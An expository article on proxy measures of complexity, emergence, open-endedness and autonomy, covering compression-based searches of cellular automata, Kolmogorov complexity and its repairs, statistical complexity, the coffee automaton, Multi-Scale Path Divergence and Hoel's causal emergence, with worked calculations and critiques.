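# Proxy Measures of Emergence, Complexity and Autonomy, and What They Leave Out

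## Why vague properties get replaced by numbers

A proxy is a quantity that researchers compute in place of a property they cannot measure directly. Proxies are common in complexity science, artificial life (the study of life through simulations and other artificial systems) and the evaluation of AI systems, because the properties of interest in these fields, such as complexity, emergence, open-endedness and autonomy, have no agreed definition. A person watching one simulation can decide whether it looks interesting without a definition, but someone writing a program to sort thousands of simulations must specify which ones to keep.

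### A search for emergence

Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov (2019), in *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems*, ran into this problem with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, with a fixed rule that sets a cell's next state from its own state and those of nearby cells. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, cells are dead or alive, and small patterns called gliders travel across the grid although the rule contains nothing about movement. Cisneros and colleagues wanted to find more rules that produce this kind of behaviour. If a cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours, there are 2^9 = 512 possible neighbourhoods and therefore 2^512 possible two-state rules, too many for anyone to watch. When the team drew rules uniformly at random, more than 99% produced only disorder.

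They began with compressed length. They ran each automaton, wrote its final state as a string of characters, compressed the string with a standard program and measured the length of the result. A blank or repetitive state shrinks to almost nothing, while a jumbled one shrinks much less. They tested the 256 simplest rules, in which the cells sit in a line, have two states and respond only to themselves and their two nearest neighbours. The six rules with the longest compressed strings all produced disorder.

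So they built a score that rewards structures for lasting. They compressed the state of the grid at two different moments, first separately and then together, and divided the sum of the separate lengths by the joint length. If a pattern from the earlier moment is still there at the later one, the joint length falls and the score rises. This time, the highest-scoring rules were those that copy every cell unchanged or shift the whole row sideways. If each state compresses to 100 bytes and the second is an exact copy of the first, the pair compresses to little more than 100 bytes, so the score is near 200/100 = 2, which is about as high as it can go.

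In measurement terms, the emergent structure that Cisneros and colleagues were looking for is the *construct*, the property one wants to measure, and the two compression scores are proxies for it. A *degenerate optimum* is a system that scores very high on the proxy but plainly lacks the construct, such as a rule that only copies its input. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a search selects for high values of the proxy. Keeping the best of a quarter of a million rules applies far more of it than keeping the better of two.

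The team eventually trained a small neural network to guess each cell from its neighbours at one moment, then tested it on a later moment. The score favours grids that are hard to predict but whose regularities carry over in time. To check the score, they looked through 500 random three-state rules and labelled 46 as interesting because they could see non-trivial structures in them. The ten top-scoring rules were all among the 46, and the top hundred contained 41 of them. The agreement is good, but some of it was built in, since the team had chosen this version of the score over others because it did best on their own data. The labels also record what a few people found interesting, so the score approximates the human judgement it was supposed to replace.

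### Four words and their several meanings

Some constructs have an agreed meaning. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) illustrates measurement with temperature, the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a substance. A reading x is the true value τ multiplied by a weight, plus an error: x = wτ + ε. Physicists agree on what τ is, so they can concentrate on ε. Psychologists have a harder time with a construct like anxiety, which, as *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) explains, observers postulate to account for behaviour and never see directly. People who use the words "emergence" or "autonomy" may not even have the same τ in mind. *Position* (2025), on the evaluation of generative AI, separates deciding what a concept means from building the instrument that measures it. It is easy to build the instrument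 without first deciding what the concept means, and the formula then becomes the definition.

**Complexity** comes from the Latin *plexus*, entwined, and *Complexity, Artificial Life, and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) takes interactions to be its main feature: the parts affect one another so much that they can't be described in isolation. In information theory, the word more often means description length, so an object is complex if the shortest program that produces it is long. A third idea is structure at many scales. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) builds on a measure of how much a picture changes as it is blurred step by step. These definitions can conflict. Random noise is about as complex as anything can be by description length, but it scores close to zero on the blurring measure.

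In its broadest sense, *Complexity, Artificial Life, and Artificial Intelligence* defines **emergence** as the presence of a property at one scale and its absence at another. For example, a bar of gold has colour and malleability, but its individual atoms don't. Gliders in a cellular automaton are an example of *weak* emergence. Observers find it useful to talk about them, but anyone who knows the rule and the state of the cells can compute the future without mentioning them. *Strong* emergence would mean that full information at one scale is not enough to derive what happens at another, usually because the whole acts back on its parts. Some scientists deny that it exists. Others have used "emergence" simply for whatever surprises them. In that sense, it measures the observer's ignorance and disappears once somebody explains the surprise.

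**Open-endedness** is roughly a system's capacity to keep producing new and interesting things without settling down. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, quote four different definitions of open-ended evolution. One requires that the possible types far outnumber the individuals, another that new adaptations keep arising in response to new challenges, another that evolution never stops at a stable optimum, and the last that complexity can increase indefinitely. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, sort the field into four kinds of ongoing generation, starting with "interesting new kinds of entities and interactions". They concede that "interesting" is vague and subjective, but they keep the word because a very simple model by Arend Hintze produces new entities without end that are all statistically much the same,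 and hardly anyone wants to count that as open-ended.

**Autonomy** has the longest history and probably the widest range of meanings. The Greek word joins "self" and "govern" and described a city-state that ran its own affairs. Today, according to *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026), it usually refers to people's ability to make informed, uncoerced decisions. For Kant it was self-legislation, in which an agent sets the principles of its own conduct. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this strong autonomy and contrasts it with the weak autonomy of a robot that chooses how to pursue goals set from outside. Engineers and regulators mostly mean the absence of supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it "to operate without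 user involvement", and the EU's AI Act, quoted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), also refers to independence from human involvement.

A program that runs calculations in the background with nobody watching is highly autonomous by the definition in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, but Kant would have found no autonomy in it. Even people who use "autonomy" to mean lack of supervision have no common scale for it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) said that the field had no standard way to measure degrees of autonomy, and a year and a half later *Defining AI Agents* (2026) still presented more than one scale. One runs from automating a single task to working without any oversight, and another grades the system by its role beside the human, from tool to expert.

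### The arithmetic behind the proxies

Researchers build many of their proxies for these properties out of a few basic tools.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. If the possible values have probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p.

- A cell that is live half the time has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit.
- A cell that is live nine times in ten has 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess it.

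Applying the formula to a whole automaton requires choosing what to count. *Output-Space Search* (2026) counts the 3×3 patches of cells that occur during a run. There are 512 possible patches, so the entropy is at most 9 bits. Dividing it by 9 gives a score between 0 and 1, with pure noise scoring close to 1.

*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It equals the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the pair: I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). For example, if X is the state of a cell that is live half the time and Y is the state of the same cell one step later, I(X;Y) measures how much knowing the cell's current state reduces uncertainty about its next one.

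- If Y always copies X, the pair has only two equally likely values, and I = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.
- If Y is independent of X, the pair has four, and I = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits.

The joint compression score of Cisneros and colleagues roughly resembles this quantity, and perfect copying maximises both, but the score uses compressed lengths instead of entropies and a ratio instead of the difference.

A *table of transition probabilities* lists, for each state a system can be in, how likely each next state is. Every row adds up to 1. An ordinary cellular automaton has a table of zeros and ones, since its rule leaves nothing to chance. Here is a system with three states and some chance in it:

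| Present state | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

- From A, the next state is A or B with equal probability, an uncertainty of 1 bit.
- From C, the next state is certainly C, an uncertainty of 0 bits.

*Coarse-graining* means describing a system by grouping its detailed states into fewer, larger ones.

- Group A and B into one state, AB. Now AB always leads to AB, and C to C, so all the uncertainty is gone.
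- Group B and C instead. The chance of moving to A is then 0.5 or 0, depending on which member of the group the system was in, and the new state has no single row of its own.

The first grouping no longer distinguishes A from B, but it makes the system perfectly predictable. Attempts to compute emergence start from this tradeoff.

### Describing, comparing and searching

People put these numbers to three uses, and a proxy that is good enough for one of them can be useless for another.

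Compressed length, for example, worked rather well as a description of the 256 simplest automata. The physicist Stephen Wolfram had sorted such rules by eye into four classes: those that die out into uniformity, those that become periodic, those that stay disordered, and those that form complex local structures, some of which move. Cisneros and colleagues found that compressed length separated the rules into clusters that matched his classes, with the complex ones in the middle. The number is therefore informative to anyone who knows to look in the middle, but a search that maximises it finds noise, which has the highest values.

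A number used to compare systems must put them in the right order. *Search of Complex Binary Cellular Automata Using Behavioral Metrics* (2014) shows that a measure can be useful for finding complex systems but doubtful for ranking them. The search generated about 10,000 rules by crossing and mutating earlier ones. Of the 1,000 closest to the Game of Life on several measures of behaviour, about 300 had gliders or other complex behaviour on inspection, far more than chance would give. But one of the most striking finds, a rule with self-replicating patterns, was further from the Game of Life than other rules found by the same method.

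The most demanding use of a proxy is as the *objective of a search*. A description has to be informative about the system being studied, and a comparison has to be right about systems already chosen. In a search, the proxy has to be right at the top of its range, among systems nobody has seen before, and the search keeps the systems that the proxy overrates. Attempts to fix a proxy do not always work. *Output-Space Search* includes in its objective a compression score of 2 × min(r, 1 − r), where r is the compressed length divided by the raw length. In theory, the score is low for both order and noise. But the raw text uses eight bits for each one-bit cell, so in all but very small runs even random cells compress to well under half the raw length, and the score keeps rising with disorder.

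People still search for such rules by score, and some searches succeed. A genetic search that optimized a complexity score led to the rule in *Self-Replicating Hierarchical Structures Emerge in a Binary Cellular Automaton* (2023), although its authors call the discovery serendipitous. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) scored all 262,144 rules in the family that includes the Game of Life. They used a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data and reused for other tasks, and a rule scored well if it kept producing images that were new by the model's measure. The Game of Life came in the top 5%, so up to about 13,000 rules may have scored higher. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues later scored the same rules with an explicit formula. They object that neural-network scores are black boxes with no link to physical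 theory. Kumar and colleagues think that formulas almost always miss the human notions they are meant to capture.

Goodhart's law, the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its construct once people use it as a target, underlies the trouble with objectives. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this observation in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and the link between those measures and inflation had broken down. The popular version, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about audits of British universities. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out that machine learning is especially exposed because training a network makes a measure the target.

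Researchers disagree about which proxies are worth using. For complexity, some think the right formula is enough. For emergence, some compute whether a coarse description of a system does better than the detailed one, while some who evaluate AI models look for abilities that appear suddenly in test scores as the models grow. For open-endedness, some compare an evolving population with a copy that runs without selection, while others drop the goal and search for novelty. The two main proxies for autonomy are how much control an agent's actions give it over its future situation and how long a task a system can finish without help.

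## The view that complexity has a formula

When a complexity score picks out the wrong systems, one response is to look for a better formula, and there is a strong case for doing so. Anyone can inspect a formula, and two groups that apply it to the same data with the same settings get the same number. People can also check it against simple cases worked out by hand. And a formula can connect a simulation to the rest of science. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) point out in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* that the entropy of information theory is essentially the Gibbs entropy of physics, and that it also approximates the length of the shortest program for a typical string from a given source.

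On this view, a measure of complexity should be low for simple objects, low for random ones, and high only for interesting objects that are neither. Entropy fails this test, and the better-known complexity measures are attempts to pass it.

### Program length and its repairs

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million ones has a very short program, a loop that prints "1" a million times. The shortest program for a million coin tosses usually has to contain the whole string. The choice of programming language matters little, because a program can include a translator from one language to another, which adds the same length for every string. No program can compute K for every string, since it would also have to solve the halting problem of deciding whether any given program ever stops. But the length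 of the output from a compressor such as gzip gives an upper limit on K, which is why compressed length is used as a proxy.

The problem with K is that random strings have the highest values. Standish addresses this in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* by adding an observer who groups all possible strings by meaning. The larger a string's group, the lower its complexity. A human reader sees all random strings as the same gibberish, so their group contains nearly all possible strings and their complexity is zero.

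Standish applied the idea to Tierra, a simulation in which small computer programs copy themselves and compete for processor time. Two organisms count as the same if they behave identically towards the others. If 20 of an organism's 80 instructions could be anything without changing its behaviour, its complexity is 60 instructions, or 300 bits at 5 bits each. In one run, complexity showed no sign of rising even though the longest organisms grew from 80 instructions to 526. An 80-instruction organism from the start of the run had a complexity of about 70 instructions, while a later one with 397 instructions had a complexity of only about 34. The calculation took nearly eight years of processor time, and Standish concedes that the results depend heavily on what counts as the same behaviour.

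Charles Bennett's *logical depth*, which needs no observer, is the time that the shortest program for x takes to run or, in a more stable version, the least time taken by any program that is nearly as short. A string of ones and a random string are both shallow, because looping and copying are quick. A table of perfect chess moves is probably deep, because a short program could compute it from the rules by searching every possible game, but would take an astronomically long time to run. Depth is very hard to estimate, although some researchers have used the time a computer takes to decompress an image as a stand-in. Aaronson and colleagues also object that the Game of Life, a short program, quickly produces patterns most people would call complex, and logical depth would rate many of them as shallow.

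Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd's *effective complexity* goes back to the length of a description, but counts only the part that describes an object's regularities. Aaronson and colleagues give the exact definition of a close relative, *sophistication*, which originated with Kolmogorov. It splits the description of x in two. The first part describes a set S of strings that includes x, which takes K(S) bits, and the second picks x out of that set, which takes log₂|S| bits. Sophistication is the smallest K(S) for which

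K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c,

where c is a small allowance. In other words, the two parts together must be about as short as the shortest program, and only the first part counts. For a million coin tosses, S can be the set of all strings of that length. For a million ones, S can contain just that string. Both sets are easy to describe, so both strings score close to zero, as they should.

Luis Antunes and Lance Fortnow proved that a more stable version of sophistication and a version of logical depth differ by at most a constant multiple of the logarithm of the string's length. This near agreement between definitions that start from such different ideas is some evidence that they describe something real.

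In practice, sophistication is of little use. It is uncomputable, and harder to approximate than K because one has to search for the best set and the best way of picking out x at the same time. It is also low for most of the things people want to measure. If a short program with some randomness produced x, then "the typical outputs of this program" is a short description of a suitable set, and x has low sophistication however intricate it looks. The same is true of a Game of Life grid that started from random cells. By this definition, simple rules almost never produce complex results, so it doesn't suit artificial-life researchers, who want to know how simple rules produce complexity.

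### Statistical complexity

James Crutchfield and Karl Young's *statistical complexity* applies to the process that produces a string, not to the string itself. It is the amount of information about the past that an observer must keep to predict the future as well as possible. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (Crutchfield, 2025) sets out how to calculate it. All pasts that lead to the same predictions form one *causal state*, and the process spends a share π of its time in each state. The statistical complexity is the entropy of those shares, C = −Σ π log₂ π. The *entropy rate*, h, is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains even for the best predictor.

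| Process | Causal states and their shares | Statistical complexity (bits) | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | One state, all the time | 0 | 1 |
| Period 2 (010101...) | Two states, 1/2 each | 1 | 0 |
| Golden mean | Two states, 2/3 and 1/3 | about 0.918 | about 0.667 |

*Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) works through examples that include two extremes, a fair coin and a period-2 sequence. Past tosses of a fair coin don't help predict the next one, so an observer has nothing to remember. A period-2 sequence alternates between two symbols, so an observer needs to remember only the last symbol to predict the rest with certainty.

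The golden mean process lies between them. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after a 0 it is always 1. The name comes from the number of sequences without two 0s in a row, which grows by a factor of the golden ratio with each added symbol. The next symbol depends only on the last one, so there are two causal states. Half of the 1s are followed by a 0 and every 0 follows a 1, so 1s make up 2/3 of the symbols and 0s make up 1/3.

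- C = 2/3 × 0.585 + 1/3 × 1.585 ≈ 0.918 bits.
- h = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 ≈ 0.667 bits per symbol, because the next symbol is a coin toss after a 1 and a certainty after a 0.

Statistical complexity is zero for pure randomness, and anyone can compute it exactly, at least for a known process with a finite number of causal states. Some processes have infinitely many. One of Crutchfield's examples starts with two biased coins, each of which scores zero on its own. If an observer doesn't know which coin is being tossed, every head or tail changes the odds, and no finite set of states is enough. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) deals with processes whose statistical complexity has no closed-form expression.

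Statistical complexity can also be the same for processes that work quite differently. In the even process, 1s come only in blocks of even length. To predict the next symbol, an observer may have to count back through a very long block, whereas in the golden mean process the last symbol is enough. Yet *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) reports the same statistical complexity and the same entropy rate for both. The mutual information between past and future does differ. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) gives about 0.25 bits for the golden mean process and 0.918 bits for the even process, which equals its statistical complexity. The theory therefore defines several exact quantities, and someone still has to decide which of them to call complexity.

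Cycles are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to maximise statistical complexity. A sequence that repeats every n steps has n causal states and spends 1/n of its time in each, so C = log₂ n. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) describes these bits as phase information, since they record where in the cycle the process is. C grows without limit as the cycle gets longer. A loop of 1,024 steps scores 10 bits, more than ten times as much as the golden mean process, and a loop of a million steps scores about 20.

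This is correct as a statement about memory, because an observer needs 10 bits to keep track of 1,024 positions. But a search that maximizes this score can end at a long, dull loop. Requiring some unpredictability as well would not help much. Replacing one symbol in the 1,024-step loop with a coin toss that has no effect on later symbols makes the entropy rate positive, but the process is just as dull and can still score 10 bits.

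### The coffee automaton

Aaronson and colleagues wanted a measure that works on a single picture of a system. In their example, cream starts as a layer on top of coffee and ends up uniformly mixed with it. Both states are easy to describe. In between, the cream forms tendrils, which take longer to describe. Entropy rises throughout, but complexity should rise and then fall.

The coffee automaton has two versions, both on a square grid that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting version, each cell holds one particle, and at each step the program picks two neighbouring particles of different kinds and swaps them. In the non-interacting version, any number of cream particles can share a cell, and each moves at random, independently of the others.

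They settled on a measure called *apparent complexity*, the entropy of a picture after smoothing. To smooth the picture, they replaced each cell with the average of a small square around it and sorted the averages into three bands: mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream. They compressed the smoothed picture with gzip and used its compressed size to estimate complexity. They used the compressed size of the original picture to estimate entropy. Smoothing removes random detail, so a thorough mixture becomes plain grey and compresses well.

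They had considered a measure closer to Crutchfield's, the mutual information between the past and the future of a point in the grid. One drawback they noticed was that fully mixed coffee scores high if only one particle moves at each step, because its random arrangement hardly changes between steps. For much the same reason, the joint compression score of Cisneros and colleagues favoured rules that copy every cell.

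The smoothed measure rose and fell as they had expected, but it did so in both versions, and in the non-interacting one this was an artifact of the bands. In a smooth gradient from cream to coffee, some row of cells lies on the border between two bands, and tiny random differences push its cells to one side or the other. The row becomes a speckled line that gzip can't compress well, which raises the measured complexity.

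To correct this, they used seven bands instead of three and changed any cell within one band of its row's most common value to that value. The rise and fall then disappeared almost entirely from the non-interacting version but remained in the interacting one.

For the non-interacting version, they proved that the corrected result was right. When particles wander independently, the expected amount of cream in a square depends only on its height and the time. If the squares are large enough, the actual amounts almost certainly stay close to the expected ones. Anyone who knows the size of the grid, n, and the number of steps, t, can therefore calculate the corrected picture. Its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about log₂ n + log₂ t bits plus a constant, so the picture never becomes complex.

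This is probably the best example in the literature of why explicit formulas are useful. The first result matched everyone's intuition, but a calculation that was possible only with a formula gave a reason to reject half of it.

The result for the interacting version is less secure. A compressor can show that a picture is simple by finding a short description of it, but it can't show that a picture is complex, because a shorter description might exist. Aaronson and colleagues say that a proof would need a lower limit on complexity, and they leave the proof as an open problem. Their correction also relies on knowing that the cream began in horizontal layers, so a different starting arrangement would need a different correction.

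The measure also depends on how the data is smoothed. Aaronson and colleagues ask who decides which details are interesting and which are incidental, and whether the measure might reflect human eyesight more than the coffee itself. They answer that the physics suggests averaging over neighbouring cells, because particles affect their neighbours. This is a good reason to prefer squares to groups of distant cells, but it doesn't determine the size of the squares, which they chose by experiment. They concede that the measure still relies on human perceptions of complexity.

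### Formulas as search objectives

Aaronson and colleagues studied one system whose behaviour they already understood, but a search has to choose among thousands of unfamiliar ones. Cisneros and colleagues searched cellular automata and found that the joint compression score stopped choosing rules that copy once they also required compressed length to grow during the run. The top rules among the 256 simplest were then complex but still structured. Two-dimensional grids needed another method, because ordinary compressors read a string from beginning to end and miss much of the pattern across rows.

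Their first substitute was a lookup table that recorded how often each state occurs at the centre of each neighbourhood. The second was the neural network they eventually adopted. Its score is L(T)/L(T+τ), where L(T) is the network's average error on the grid it learned from and L(T+τ) is its error on the same automaton τ steps later. This method differs considerably from using a foundation model to judge which images look new, because the network has only ten hidden units and the team trained it from scratch for each automaton.

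The network ranked the 500 hand-labelled rules far better than the table did. Average precision, which is high when the interesting rules come near the top of the ranking, was 0.54 for the network and 0.10 for the table. Because so few of the rules were interesting, a random ranking would get about 0.09, barely below the table's score.

The gap was much smaller when the team used the scores to sort rules into interesting and uninteresting. The network classified 95.3% of the rules correctly, the table 92.6%, and a pair of cut-offs on compressed length 91.3%. Labelling every rule uninteresting was correct for 90%. The test set had about 150 rules, so the network got roughly eight more right than that last method. In *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*, Cisneros (2022) is himself cautious about fixed objectives, because the steps to a complex result often seem to lead away from it.

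Akhtyrchenko and colleagues want a formula grounded more firmly in physics. They start from *multiscale structural complexity*, which measures how much a picture changes as it is blurred step by step. The measure derives from renormalisation, a method physicists use to study how a system's description changes with scale. Nested patterns, such as those in biological tissue, score highest. Researchers have used the measure to detect phase transitions in quantum systems, and when it leaves out the finest and coarsest scales, it follows people's judgements of how complex an image looks. But it applies to still pictures, so it does not capture the movement of artificial life.

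Their own measure, Multi-Scale Path Divergence, came out in June 2026 and does something similar with time.

1. Choose a short window of time and record how each part of the system changes during it. For particles, this is the distribution of their movements. For cells, it is the frequency of each combination of neighbourhood and next state.
2. Work out how much these distributions differ from one part to another, on average. This is the *heterogeneity* of the window. If a share p of the parts behaves in one way, the rest in another, and the distance between the two behaviours is D, the heterogeneity is 2p(1 − p)D.
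3. Repeat this for every window to get a series of values over time.
4. Average the series over longer and longer stretches. At each step, measure how much the averaging changed the series, relative to the size of the series.

The score is a weighted average of the changes in the last step. If heterogeneity is constant, as in the series 1, 1, 1, 1, averaging changes nothing and the score is 0. The series 0, 0, 2, 2 has the same mean. Averaging it in pairs changes nothing, but averaging all four values does, so with equal weights it scores 0.25.

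Akhtyrchenko and colleagues intended constant heterogeneity to score zero, so that a fixed mixture of fast and slow particles would not count as complex. But a stable community of organisms with different behaviors in fixed proportions would also score zero. The series 0, 2, 0, 2 also scores 0.25, so in this small example, alternating between two values scores the same as a lasting change.

The measure mostly worked as intended on artificial test cases. Motionless particles scored exactly zero, while random motion and a single moving blob scored almost zero. A blob that split into separately moving groups scored highest. A sudden change that affected all the particles at once scored low, which the designers attribute to the choice of window.

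They then tried it on three kinds of simulation. Flow-Lenia is a continuous cellular automaton in which patterns compete for a fixed amount of matter. Life-like automata are the family of rules that includes the Game of Life. In Particle Life++, a small neural network determines how coloured particles attract and repel one another.

In the first test, settings optimised for the score beat random settings in nine of ten groups on Flow-Lenia and in all seven on Particle Life++, and the best Life-like rules scored well above random ones. This shows that a search can raise the score, but it isn't evidence that the high-scoring systems are complex. In Flow-Lenia, changing only the random numbers altered a run about as much as changing the rule, so the team held the random numbers fixed. A high score there therefore applies to a rule run with those particular random numbers.

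The second test is more informative because it compares heterogeneity with something outside the formula. The team took saved states from a run and continued each one several times with different random numbers or small disturbances. In all ten Flow-Lenia runs, the more heterogeneous states had more varied futures, and Life-like automata showed a similar association. However, the Flow-Lenia evidence depends on a neural network trained on images, the kind of black box the formula was supposed to replace. The team used the network to measure how far two futures differed, because comparing pixels would treat a pattern that had merely moved as a new one.

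The third test was about frustration, a term from physics for competing interactions that keep a system from settling down. The team temporarily disrupted each system's spatial organisation and measured how much this changed its later course. The effect was larger in optimised systems in eight of ten groups on Flow-Lenia and six of seven on Particle Life++, but neither result was statistically significant. The team did not run the frustration test on Life-like automata, and it did not establish the link between heterogeneity and varied futures on Particle Life++, where disturbed runs soon return to their earlier behaviour. Yet the team claims in the abstract that all three findings also hold on Life-like automata and Particle Life++.

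Akhtyrchenko and colleagues have not yet shown that their formula works as well as a neural-network score. They planned to test whether optimising the formula produces systems as rich as those that neural-network objectives produce, but they found no workable way to measure richness. They also left a direct comparison of the two kinds of score to a later paper, after preliminary runs were inconclusive.

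## The view that emergence can be computed by comparing levels of description

A complexity formula gives one number for one description of a system. Another approach is to describe the same system twice, once in full detail and once coarsely, and compare the two. Under this approach, emergence is present when the coarse description is more informative, or has more causal power, than the detailed one. People also use "emergence" to mean sudden jumps in language-model test scores, which is a separate idea.

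Hoel (2025) argues in *Causal Emergence 2.0* that a coarse description of a system can be better than a detailed one for identifying causes, though not for prediction. The details should always predict at least as well, because anyone who knows them can work out the coarse description. Suppose a thermostat reads 20°C. The exact state of every particle in the room would be enough to predict the reading, but it is a poor answer to what caused it, because countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading. The temperature of the room is a better answer, since a different temperature would have produced a different reading.

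### Effective information

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi turned this intuition into a calculation in 2013. They measure causal power by *effective information*, which is how much, in bits, a system's present state determines its next state. To compute it, they set the system to each of its states with equal probability, record the state that follows, and take the mutual information between the initial and following states.

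Setting the state, instead of waiting for it to occur, is meant to separate causes from correlations. In an example from The Intrinsic Perspective's *a primer on causal emergence*, June swimwear sales could predict July air conditioner sales, but changing swimwear sales would not change air conditioner sales.

For a system with a known table of transition probabilities, effective information is the entropy of the average row minus the average entropy of the rows. In *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduce it with a four-state system. If the system starts in state 1, 2 or 3, it moves at random among those three states, and if it starts in state 4, it stays there.

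| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

- The average row is 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, which has an entropy of 2 bits.
- Each of the first three rows has an entropy of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, and the last has none, so the average is 3/4 × 1.585 ≈ 1.19 bits.
- The effective information is 2 − 1.19 ≈ 0.81 bits.

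Now group states 1 to 3 into one state. The coarse system has two states, and each always leads to itself.

- The average row is 1/2, 1/2, which has an entropy of 1 bit.
- Both rows have an entropy of zero.
- The effective information is 1 bit.

The coarse description therefore gains about 0.19 bits, and this gain is what Hoel calls *causal emergence*.

In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) explains how a smaller description can score higher. Effective information is the size of the description (log₂ n for n states) multiplied by its *effectiveness*, which is determinism minus degeneracy. Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor, and degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same successor. Grouping states always reduces the size, but it can raise effectiveness enough to increase the product. In the four-state example, grouping cuts the size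 from 2 bits to 1 but raises effectiveness from 0.41 to 1.

The gain is larger in Hoel's eight-state version, where the system moves at random among seven states and never leaves the eighth if it starts there. The detailed description has 0.55 bits and the coarse one still has 1. As the number of states grows, the detailed figure shrinks towards zero while the coarse figure stays at 1 bit.

A system without randomness can also show causal emergence. Hoel's example is a network of six AND gates, each of which turns on only if both its inputs were on. Many different states of this network have the same successor, so its degeneracy is 0.59 and its effective information is 2.43 bits. The best grouping of states removes this overlap and raises the effective information to 3 bits. Causal emergence is impossible when every detailed state leads with certainty to a successor that no other state shares,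 because the detailed description is then already perfect.

### Where the extra bits come from

Critics of the theory have concentrated on the equal probabilities. In the detailed calculation, each of the four states has a probability of 1/4. In the coarse calculation, the group and state 4 have 1/2 each, which amounts to 1/6 for each state in the group. The comparison looks different if both descriptions use the same odds:

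| Odds of setting states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Detailed description | Coarse description |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With either set of odds, the two descriptions carry the same information. Grouping states can lose information but can't add any while the odds stay the same. The gain of 0.19 bits comes from comparing the detailed description in the first row with the coarse description in the second.

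Hoel regards this as the point of the theory. He compares a system to a noisy telephone line. The line is fixed, but a sender who chooses the right code can get more information through it. A coarse description is like a code that avoids the noisy distinctions. The analogy is sound, but the sender chooses the code, and getting more information through the line doesn't show that the code has causal power over it.

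Philosophers have questioned roughly this point. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, asks whether the gain is genuinely causal or emergent, and concludes that effective information supports only an epistemic kind of emergence, which concerns what investigators can learn from a description. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, takes the theory to claim that large-scale systems contain information about their future that their smallest parts do not. The table above refutes that claim, if the theory does make it.

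Hoel replies that each level deserves its own experiment. To find out whether a light switch controls a bulb, people compare the switch up with the switch down, and they give the two positions equal weight without counting the atoms in each. A randomised trial works the same way. This is a good reason to use equal odds when the question is about switches, but a weaker reason to subtract a number computed with one set of odds from a number computed with another and attribute the difference to the system. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) still sets the coarse variable directly to equal odds.

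Another objection is that the grouping itself can manufacture the result. Setting a system to a coarse state means setting it to one of the detailed states inside, and Hoel takes the plain average over all of them. This is harmless in the four-state example, because states 1 to 3 behave identically. It matters when they don't. Consider three states:

- A leads to A or B with equal probability.
- B leads to A or B with probability 0.4 each, and to C with probability 0.2.
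- C always leads to C.

The effective information is about 0.73 bits. Grouping A and B raises it to about 0.76, so this counts as causal emergence. But A never leads to C and B does so one time in five, so the coarse description's figure of one in ten is wrong for both. Total cholesterol is a familiar example. It combines two sorts of cholesterol with different effects on the heart, so the effect of raising the total depends on which sort went up.

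One response is to restrict which groupings are allowed. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) accepts a grouping only if its coarse states reproduce the system's large-scale behaviour by themselves and each coarse state is a good enough substitute for the detailed states it summarises. Yuan and colleagues point out that choosing the grouping with the most effective information is also an objective rule, provided that only one grouping has the maximum.

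### The 2025 reformulation

Hoel responded by changing the measure. *Causal Emergence 2.0* drops the size factor and keeps effectiveness, now written as determinism plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is 1 minus degeneracy. Hoel still recommends equal odds at each level but no longer needs them to find emergence.

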